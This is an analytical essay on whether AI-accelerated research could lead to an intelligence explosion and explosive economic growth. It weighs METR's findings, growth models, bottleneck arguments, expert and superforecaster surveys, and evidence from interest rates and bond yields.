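Naam's figures are better evidence about autonomy than about speed. An AI system with an 86% chance of success on each short task will complete ten in a row only 22% of the time if it can't correct its mistakes. That is far too unreliable to run a research programme alone, but the same system could save a great deal of time if a person checked each step.

METR's finding is about the second situation. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. According to Naam, Anthropic's chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks and completing none autonomously. A 16-minute horizon at OpenAI is therefore compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic, but much harder to reconcile with claims that AI is about to do the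 research without people.

### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A doubled pace might be a one-time gain, like giving every researcher a faster computer. In the growth equation, that would raise k, so growth would be faster but would not keep accelerating. METR compared the average rates before and after October 2025, and two averages can't show whether the pace is still rising.

For acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI must speed up research by more than enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, tried in September 2026 to estimate how strong that effect would need to be. The calculation has three steps:

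1. The amount of computing needed to train a model of given ability has fallen by about two thirds a year, so algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year. Research effort, counting both staff and computing, has also roughly tripled each year. Efficiency has therefore grown in proportion to effort.
2. If training compute stays the same, a model needs about 15% more algorithmic efficiency to gain one point on the ECI.
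3. If better AI is the only source of extra research effort, each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%. Otherwise the next point will take longer than the last.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

To see whether AI was having that much effect, Cunningham and his co-authors compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain, which over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

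The 9% figure is probably too high because it counts a gain in personal productivity as an equal gain in total research effort. If researchers account for a third of that effort, a fourfold personal gain raises the total by a factor of only 1.6, or about 3% per point. The feedback would then need to be about five times as strong to sustain itself. Naam independently put this at five to ten times, so the two analyses may be closer than they appear.

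However, an average over 16 points may hide a recent change. Anthropic employees' estimate of their own productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. With researchers at a third of the total, doubling their output raises research effort by 26%. On the paper's figures, that would sustain acceleration if the newer model scored no more than about 1.5 points above Mythos 5. The polls are too weak to support a conclusion, but Cunningham and his co-authors also think the effect is getting stronger. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

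The threshold is uncertain too, so comparing 9% with 15% does not precisely measure how close an intelligence explosion is. The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but published estimates range from 1.5-fold growth, for small training runs, to tenfold. At tenfold, all else equal, the threshold would drop from 15% to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. At 2.5-fold, one estimate for the largest training runs, it would rise to about 18%. It would also be higher than 15% if research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, which OpenAI's hundredfold shift toward coding models makes plausible.

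Garicano and Imas reach a similar conclusion using a different method. AI progress has accelerated, but each unit has cost more than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. They also fitted an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely but, as with chip design, doesn't rule one out, because the number of AI researchers could grow fast enough to compensate.

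The calculation also assumes that better algorithms can replace computing power. Past improvements in algorithms seem to have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If that is generally true, a laboratory whose AI researchers produced many ideas might have to wait for more chips before most of those ideas were useful. The feedback would continue, but only as fast as the company could build data centres.

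### Data and extrapolation

More data would settle several of these disagreements. Anthropic could show how METR arrived at 80%, and other companies could let METR repeat the exercise to show whether Anthropic was only catching up. It would help both sides to know what share of research budgets goes on running AI agents, but Cunningham and his co-authors found almost no public data on this. Better records of real tasks, with some measure of their difficulty, would show whether the models at OpenAI had stopped improving or their users had become more ambitious.

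Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-complete automation plausible by the end of that year. He has also used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. Both results are estimates rather than measurements. The first assumes that the last and hardest parts of research will be automated as quickly as the easier parts. The second depends on a relationship between test scores and time horizons that comes from older models.

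METR gives some support to extending the trend. It found no evidence that shortages of ideas, computing power or data would seriously hold back further progress in the next 12 months. But it said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its current view. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version of the report. Several forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, moved their dates forward after the report came out.

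Others expect data to become the bottleneck. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that in mathematics and programming, AI can write its own practice problems and keep the ones whose answers pass a check. A model learning to judge which research direction will produce results in two years has no such check. Some evidence suggests that AI is improving at research decisions anyway. In a comparison Anthropic published, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

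Dwarkesh Patel argues that judgement may matter less in AI research than people think. He compares the research to the kind of mathematics that AI suddenly became very good at, where enormous persistence uncovers many results that people had missed. This is plausible for some of the work, because AI agents can try thousands of small changes to a training program and a computer can measure whether each one helps.

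But a large supply of missed improvements may produce only a burst of progress. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, persistence can at most double the efficiency of that part. Cunningham and his co-authors call such bursts "growth spurts" and expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. They also warn that AI progress could speed up in the narrow abilities that improve algorithms but not in those that most companies would pay for. Anthropic's models could then keep improving at twice the old rate on well-specified tasks while a hospital or a law firm noticed much less change.

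## Whether faster AI progress would mean faster economic growth

According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s. Yet American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and computers did not change that rate. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, makes the same point about electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. The economy may have needed all these technologies just to keep growing at 2%.

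Faster AI progress might make no visible difference to economic growth, just as some earlier inventions made none. But each of those inventions took over some kinds of work and left the rest to people. Singularity forecasters expect AI to be different because it might eventually be able to do all the work that people can do.

### How slow steps limit a fast economy

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and a machine can speed up 80 of them. If the machine works ten times as fast as a person, those 80 hours shrink to 8. The other 20 don't change, so the job takes 28 hours and is done about 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast machine would leave 20 hours of work, so the job can't be done more than five times as fast.

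At that point, shrinking the slow part saves more time than improving the machine. If only 10 of the original 100 hours could not be sped up, the tenfold machine would finish the job in 19 hours. With 20 such hours, even an infinitely fast machine would take 20.

An economy is more flexible than a single job, because people can change what they buy and how they produce things. Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. When σ is zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for having none of another.

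Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what would happen if one part of the economy became infinitely productive and everything else stayed the same. If that part accounts for a fraction x of gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output, then GDP is multiplied by

(1/(1 − x))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| What becomes unlimited | Share of GDP (x) | GDP multiplied by, at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
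|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 for their main results. At that value, free and unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1%, since people would soon have all the software they could use but would still need houses and haircuts. Unlimited cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker can do at a computer, would raise GDP by 19%. The table also shows how much these results depend on σ, particularly once machines do nearly everything.

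The 19% is probably too low even if σ is right, because the formula leaves out workers changing occupations. If AI did all the office work, office workers would look for other jobs. If they all moved into the remaining occupations and were as good at them as the people already there, the number of people doing that work would double, and GDP in the same model would rise by about 48%. Retraining a lawyer as an electrician takes years, so the gain might start near 19% and climb.

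Both are one-off gains. Spread over twenty years, they would raise annual growth from 2% to about 3% or 4%. That would be the fastest sustained growth in American history, but still far below explosive growth.

### Automating nearly everything, and everything

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), show that an economy can automate more and more of its work without growing any faster, because of Baumol's cost disease. When machines make something cheap, people buy more of it but spend a smaller share of their income on it, as happened with food. Spending moves to whatever machines still can't do, and those activities increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows.

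In one example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. If the fraction were 3%, people would be doing less than 5% of all tasks after a century. Output could still grow at a steady rate, and workers would end up with about two thirds of all income for the few tasks left to them. So even if machines did 95% of tasks, that alone would not be a reason to expect growth to explode.

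The outcome is very different if machines take over the last task still done by people, because an economy can manufacture machines but not workers. More output then pays for more machines, which produce more output, with no slow human step in the loop.

Jones and Tonetti simulate economic growth as AI automates both production and research. In their slow version, machines improve as fast as they have in American business generally, and growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In the fast version, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, and growth reaches almost 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

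A single number, which works like the growth exponent r, measures the strength of the feedback. It is 0.95 in the slow version and 2.06 in the fast one. With r = 2.06 and growth starting at 4.2% a year, the simple growth equation goes to infinity after 23 years. In the full simulation this takes about 40 years, because machines must first take over the remaining human tasks.

Neither date is reliable enough to plan around. The fast version starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate. Earlier accounts of the same research put the explosion much later. Princeton (2026) summarised a February talk by Tonetti as forecasting a 75-year delay, and Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, gave the date as some time after 2100.

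The historical estimates behind the simulations are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimate drops to 0.1 points.

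The slow version also assumes that AI will spread through the economy like earlier machines. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes this assumption. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones presented, mainly because the blogger expects automation to come earlier. Better economic theory can't settle this disagreement because it is about what machines will be able to do.

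Bottlenecks could delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harm. Jones points out that damaging a single weak link can do great harm, so an AI system that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system. A pension fund might face that danger decades before any rise in its returns.

### What machines that build machines would need

Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's 2023 review of the arguments both consider AI that automates the production of goods and ideas. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023; published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026) considers the two kinds of automation separately and finds that automating the production of goods matters more.

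The main condition for faster growth is that machines become a good enough substitute for labour that growth can continue without more or better workers. Growth would then speed up dramatically even without further inventions, because machines could build more machines. If the machines also kept improving, growth would keep accelerating. Automating research alone might not be enough, because someone would still have to build what the AI researchers designed.

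A technical note by Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives a formula for the growth rate of a fully automated economy that nothing else holds back:

growth = (share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines) − depreciation

The table shows what explosive growth would require. The first row uses the note's example of machines that produce 50 cents of output a year for each dollar they cost, and Jones and Tonetti's figures for investment and depreciation.

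| Yearly output per dollar of machines | Share of output invested | Yearly depreciation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| $0.50 | 70% | 5% | 30% |
| $1.75 | 20% | 5% | 30% |
| $2.75 | 20% | 25% | 30% |

Full automation would not be enough for explosive growth if machines cost and produced about what they do in the first row. Explosive growth would also require society to invest 70% of its output, or the machines to produce output worth their cost in about seven months. If they wore out or became obsolete as fast as computers do, roughly the last row, they would have to be even more productive.

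These figures have to cover the whole supply chain. A robot that can assemble another robot in a day has not reproduced itself if the parts came from a chip factory that took four years to build. The cost of the new robot includes its share of the factory, the mine and the power station. Robots might build all of these much more cheaply than people do, but nobody has yet shown that they can.

Robotics is the most obvious bottleneck for now. Trammell and Korinek describe it as progressing more slowly than cognitive tasks. An economy with excellent AI and mediocre robots would be close to the 19% case, where machines do all the office work and people do everything else.

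Slow experiments are the next constraint, because each dollar's worth of machines can produce more per year only if someone finds and tests better designs. This would limit how quickly growth accelerated more than it would limit how fast existing robots could copy themselves.

The physical supply of energy could allow ten or twenty years of explosive growth, if companies could build power stations fast enough, though it could rule out a century of it. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. If energy use rose in step with output, growth of 30% a year would multiply it by 14 in a decade, to less than 0.3% of the energy in that sunlight. After about 32 years, energy use would equal all of it.

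Other natural resources could slow growth without stopping it. Trammell and Korinek put these resources' share of the economy below 5%. If that share stayed constant, which is the case they consider most carefully, each 1% of technological progress would produce 20% growth once machines did all the work, compared with about 1.5% today. But if nothing could replace some scarce resource, its owners would collect a growing share of income and growth would eventually stall.

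The effect of regulation on growth is harder to model. If a factory needs three years for permits and one year for construction, building it ten times faster cuts the total only from 4 years to 3.1. But a government can approve a hundred factories at once, and companies can apply for permits before they have the robots, so slow approvals might delay a boom by several years without making it much smaller. A government that feared falling behind a rival might also waive the permits. Rules that permanently reserve work for people, such as a requirement that a human doctor sign every prescription, would limit growth much more, because the work would still include a human step for as long as the rules lasted.

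Customers could have the same effect as regulators. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport and religious services as work that people may still want humans to do. Whether this would hold back measured growth depends on how much of their income people spend on such services.

Trammell and Korinek also have an argument for eventual rapid growth that doesn't depend on an AI breakthrough. If machines that can do all human work are possible at some price, however high, and wages keep rising, the machines will one day be cheaper than people. This seems right, but it doesn't establish when this would happen. If running a robot that could replace any worker cost twenty times a person's wage, and that cost never fell, wages growing at 2% a year would take about 150 years to catch up.

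### Why some estimates are so small

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects AI to raise productivity very little in the near term. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimates the gain by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI will affect by the average saving on that work. For example, if AI affected 5% of the economy's costs and reduced them by 15%, productivity would rise by 0.75%.

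Jones and Tonetti report Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or less than 1% in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Even the higher figure would only raise growth from 2% to 2.7%.

Acemoglu's method is reasonable for technology that already exists, but it leaves out most of what singularity forecasters discuss, including work that AI may learn to do later and AI that speeds up research. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) observes that low estimates consider only recent models such as GPT-4, while the highest ones assume human-level AI and recursive self-improvement. Estimates based on GPT-4 therefore give planners almost no information about the effects of a superhuman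 AI researcher.

O'Neill and colleagues think this difference in expected technology largely explains why economists and AI researchers disagree. If so, the two groups should agree once they imagine the same AI. But Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' disagreement came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from beliefs about how soon it would arrive. So the argument over bottlenecks would probably continue even if everyone accepted the AI companies' forecasts about their own products.

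### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, another Nobel laureate, modeled an economy heading for a singularity, worked out which signs should appear in advance, and looked for them in economic data.

Hanson describes a version of the model in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias. The number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, such as computers, is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, cheap computing can make up for scarce labour. Capital gradually takes a larger share of income, and growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes.

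Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In an economy approaching one, productivity growth should be rising, but he found that it was slowing. Capital's share of income should also be rising toward 100%. By Hanson's count, the data contradicted four of the six predictions. A commenter on a forum post about Nordhaus's paper counted seven tests, of which five failed and the other two pointed to a singularity more than a century away.

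Nordhaus made his data and code public, so repeating his tests should be fairly easy, but nobody appears to have published a full rerun that covers the years since ChatGPT's release. Figures from other work allow a rough check on two of the tests. ITIF's *Will AI be the next growth engine?* (2025) reports that American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6% a year after that, so the test for accelerating productivity growth still fails.

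Capital's share of income in American business has risen, as Nordhaus's model requires. In Jones and Tonetti's data, it was 33% in both 1975 and 2000, but 42% in 2023. At the rate since 2000, it would not reach 100% until about 2170. The increase also began long before chatbots, so AI may have had little to do with it.

The tests are good evidence that no singularity was under way before 2020. They are weaker evidence about the 2030s, because they are designed to detect a slow build-up like the one in Nordhaus's model. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth accelerates for decades while capital's share of income stays almost constant, so an economy could fail a test based on that share and still be speeding up. A sudden improvement in robots might give no warning in the economic data.

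### The first years of use

Workers adopted chatbots quickly, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), cited in Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), found only small effects on earnings and recorded hours in the first years. Other studies in Ruan's review found that AI made people more productive at particular tasks, including professional writing and customer support, with the biggest gains among less skilled or less experienced workers.

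The bottleneck calculation can account for both findings. If writing takes a fifth of someone's week and AI makes it twice as fast, she saves a tenth of the week, and her employer may have nothing valuable for her to do with that time. The same pattern appears on a larger scale in software, where Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implied only about a doubling of researchers' productivity.

Gains could also be small because investment has yet to pay off. Ruan summarises work by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) on the "productivity J-curve". Companies that adopt a major technology first spend heavily on training and reorganisation, which statisticians mostly don't count as investment. Measured productivity therefore understates actual productivity at first, then improves when the new methods start to work.

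Electricity was slow to bring economic benefits. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) said that factories did not finish switching to electricity until the 1940s, some seventy years after Edison began his experiments with electric light. He quoted the historian Paul David, who called the electric factory "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". If AI took as long, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, companies would not finish adopting it until the early 2090s, decades after today's thirty-year-olds had retired.

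Weak productivity figures fit the J-curve just as well as they fit Acemoglu's view that AI has little to offer, so prices and wages may be more informative than output. If bottlenecks are holding the economy back, spending should shift toward work that machines can't do, and electricians' and carers' pay should rise relative to programmers'. If machines are instead replacing labour everywhere, workers' share of income should fall quickly, including in manual jobs.

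GDP might not capture some of the most important changes. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based medical research could give people alive today several more decades of healthy life, and that this might matter more than AI's effect on economic growth. A pension fund's investments could then grow at the usual 2% or 3% while its members lived twenty years longer than it had planned for.

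## What experts, forecasters and investors expect

Economic models can't settle when AI will be able to do all human work, because that date is one of their inputs, so the alternative is to collect people's judgements. Surveys of people who build AI show what they believe, but they may be no better than anyone else at predicting when it will reach a given level. Panels that include experienced forecasters partly address this weakness. Bond prices have another advantage, because investors lose money when they are wrong. But a price reflects many beliefs at once, so it is hard to isolate the one about AI.

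### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey of its kind, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Its questions were almost identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the answers can be compared.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of being able to outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, if science continued undisrupted. The 50% date had been 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved 13 years closer in little more than a year. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. A pension fund that had based a plan on the 2022 date would have needed to revise it almost at once.

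AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. Respondents gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task in 2047 could also do every occupation that year. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap, because both questions were about what machines could do, not what employers would choose to use.

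Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short and well defined, such as writing a program, while "occupation" makes them think of everything a nurse or a plumber deals with in a year. Whatever the reason, the researchers don't seem to have had a settled date in mind before they were asked. Quoting 2047 without 2116 therefore reports the effect of the wording as well as what the researchers believe.

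### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments on world events.

The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A system that could replace almost every office worker but was a mediocre judge or architect would not qualify.

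The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by around 2057. The 2050 figure is half of 80%, the panel's estimate of the chance that AGI arrives this century, because 2050 is the even-odds date only if it does. People often quote 2050 without that condition, and a planner who did the same would be about seven years too early. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

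On average, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as farming did, which is higher than the 20% chance implied for AGI by 2039. Part of the difference could come from comparing an average with a median. The rest makes sense if AI could transform society while still failing an AGI test that covers every office job.

Superforecasters are more cautious than experts on some questions but not others. They expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the experts do. But in a pilot study described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), they were much more doubtful that AI would speed up its own development. The median superforecaster gave an 8% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, measured by growth in computing power adjusted for better algorithms, while the median expert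 gave 20%. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but that finding uses a different measure and covers only one company, so it doesn't show which group's forecast is more accurate. The 2026 panel answered six months before METR published that finding.

One question in an earlier round was hard to interpret. The institute asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each of three scenarios as the best description of 2030. Someone who answered 20% might have been certain that a fifth of the panel would choose that scenario, so the answer can't be read as a 20% chance of the scenario happening. The institute revised its report after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the problem.

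### Metaculus, and the effect of definitions

Metaculus is a website that combines people's forecasts of future events. Its best-known AI question asks when a single system will pass a demanding conversation test, show general robotic abilities and score well on a set of knowledge tests. Forecasters can revise their answers at any time, so the site shows how opinion responds to news. On or near 30 dates when leading companies released major models between November 2022 and December 2025, the median arrival date moved closer 17 times and further away 13 times.

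Forecasts outside Metaculus have also moved both later and earlier. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the interviewer Rob Wiblin says he recorded a video about why many experts' forecasts had moved later, but they started moving earlier again before he published it.

Another Metaculus question is whether AI with human-level intelligence will exist before 2040. Forecasters have put the chance above 95% since late 2023. Forecasts by the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply a 20% chance by 2039, but the two groups probably have different kinds of AI in mind.

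| Who answered | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), median of its forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Metaculus users | AI has human-level intelligence | Over 95% by 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
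| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in all office work | 40% by 2047 |
| Experts, 2026 | The same | 40% by 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

In the AI Impacts survey, changing "task" to "occupation" moved the forecast by 69 years. On the 2026 panel, experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their medians were three years apart. Much of the apparent disagreement about the speed of AI therefore comes from different definitions of the milestone being forecast.

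Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts. A survey cited by the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish asked AI researchers and economists when they expected "human-level machine intelligence". The median AI researcher expected it before 2050, and the median economist after 2070. The gap probably reflects what each profession knows and assumes, although the answers also depended on how the question was phrased.

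A forecast is most useful to a planner when its definition matches the project. For someone choosing a career in programming, the first row of the table is the most relevant. None of the forecasts in the table is much help to a vaccine programme that depends on laboratory work.

### Why interest rates should rise

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to infer what investors expect from AI. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die soon. Either belief should push real rates up.

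Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone when her spending doubles. If her spending will be 20% higher next year, a dollar then is worth 1/1.2 as much to her as a dollar now. She is also impatient, and wants 1% extra for waiting a year. She will save a dollar only if she gets back at least 1.2 × 1.01 = $1.21, an interest rate of 21%. If she expects her spending to grow by only 2%, she needs 1.02 × 1.01 = $1.03, or 3%.

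If a whole country expected 20% growth and the rate were still 3%, nearly everyone would want to borrow and almost nobody would want to lend. The rate would have to rise until enough people were willing to save. Economists summarise this as

real interest rate = impatience + (response × expected growth)

The response measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. It is 1 in the example and ranges from about 0.5 to 5 in Chow and colleagues' paper. At 20% growth, that range gives interest rates from 11% to 101%. A yearly chance of extinction raises interest rates just as extra impatience does, so a high interest rate could mean that investors expect a boom or a catastrophe.

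Actual rates were far below these levels. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid 1.6% at the end of 2022 and less than zero earlier that year. In 2021 Britain sold a 50-year bond at a real rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth.

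They also checked whether rates had predicted growth in the past. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, when real rates were higher, growth tended to be faster over the next ten years or more. This supports the theory for ordinary changes in growth, though the data cover only a few decades and the periods overlap. Nobody has observed investors preparing for growth of 20% or 30%.

### How much a low rate rules out

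The 21% in the example assumes that everybody is certain of the boom. A modest chance of one raises long-term rates surprisingly little.

Suppose investors see a 20% chance that, within 30 years, extra money will be worthless because everyone is either enormously rich or dead, and otherwise expect normal growth. A 30-year bond then has only an 80% chance of being useful to them, so its price falls by 20%. That discount raises the bond's annual interest rate by only about 0.75 percentage points. Even a 50% chance raises it by only 2.3 points.

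Short bonds are more sensitive because the same discount is spread over fewer years. A 20% chance of such a transition within ten years would add 2.3 points to the rate on a ten-year bond, and a 50% chance would add 7.2. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors did not expect a transition within a decade, as Chow and colleagues also emphasise. They are much weaker evidence about 2050, because the effect of a 20% chance of a transition by then would be hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in bond markets.

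Investors could also have been ignoring AI. Chow and colleagues point out that bond prices can reflect expectations about AI even if ordinary savers ignore it, as long as bond traders do not. But traders' attention may not be enough, because a bet on higher rates in 2040 could lose money for years before paying off, and clients might withdraw their money first. Bond prices may therefore be weak evidence about a distant event even if many traders have thought about it.

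### How bonds respond to new models

The level of interest rates depends on much besides AI, including ageing populations and government debt. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks instead at how rates changed when AI companies released new models. If investors take transformative AI seriously, a release that changes their expectations should also change the yields on bonds with no direct connection to AI.

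The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper used 15 release dates from five companies, according to MIT Sloan. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates from four companies, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi measured the change in bond yields, the rates of return that buyers get at current prices, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, and also from 30 days before to 30 after. To test whether the changes could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates.

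Yields fell around model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, which is large for this market. They were still lower about six weeks after a release. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases according to whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that moved the date earlier. Changes around the other 13 were smaller and not statistically significant. So bond yields seem to have responded to progress in AI, but they fell, while the simple theory predicts a rise.

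The evidence is reasonably good, though not conclusive. The pattern remained when any single release was removed, and it held for long-term bonds after controls for other economic news. Across all 30 releases, the 15-day result was still significant after a correction for testing many bonds, but the 30-day result was not. Sixteen of the releases came in 2025, so their windows overlap heavily, and the method assumes that each release had a similar effect. Nvidia's share price showed no clear pattern around the same dates. That is odd if investors were learning something important about AI, although a share price can stay flat when good and bad expectations cancel out.

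### Why good news might lower rates

In the simple theory, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited wealth. By Andrews and Farboodi's calculation, each release would have lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in expected growth would add up to 1.47 points, most of the 2% growth usual in the United States. Investors seem unlikely to have become that pessimistic while paying record prices for AI companies. Andrews and Farboodi also find the figures surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

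The gains from AI may go to relatively few people. Chow and colleagues expected this to have little effect on interest rates, because wealthy investors have the most influence on prices and growth of 30% would benefit nearly everyone. The economist Caleb Maresca disagrees. In his model, summarized in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. The rate falls because wealth shifts toward people who own risky assets, and those who rely on wages and safe bonds save more because they expect to become poorer.

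A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had reached the opposite result. In its model, a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the AI arrives, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%. Both models assume that AI replaces most human labour, so even a confident forecast of full automation would not show whether rates should rise or fall.

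Greater risk can also lower rates, because people save more when they are unsure of their future income. The basic formula with a response of 1 subtracts half the variance of growth from the interest rate. Suppose expected growth rises from 2% to 4%, but its standard deviation rises from almost zero to 20 percentage points. Half of 0.2² is 0.02, so the uncertainty lowers the rate by two points, which cancels the effect of faster growth and leaves the rate at 3%. However, when Andrews and Farboodi tested for this, uncertainty appeared to explain very little of the fall in yields.

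The case for saving also depends on the kind of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings only more of what people already buy, an extra dollar loses value as they get richer, but new goods can keep it valuable. Someone who expects money to buy an extra twenty years of healthy life in 2045 has a good reason to save more now, however rich she expects to be.

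In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that falling yields may instead reflect good news about AI. Faster growth would make it easier for the United States to pay its debts, so investors would accept a lower return on its bonds. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this in the price of insurance against an American default, which showed no strong pattern around the releases.

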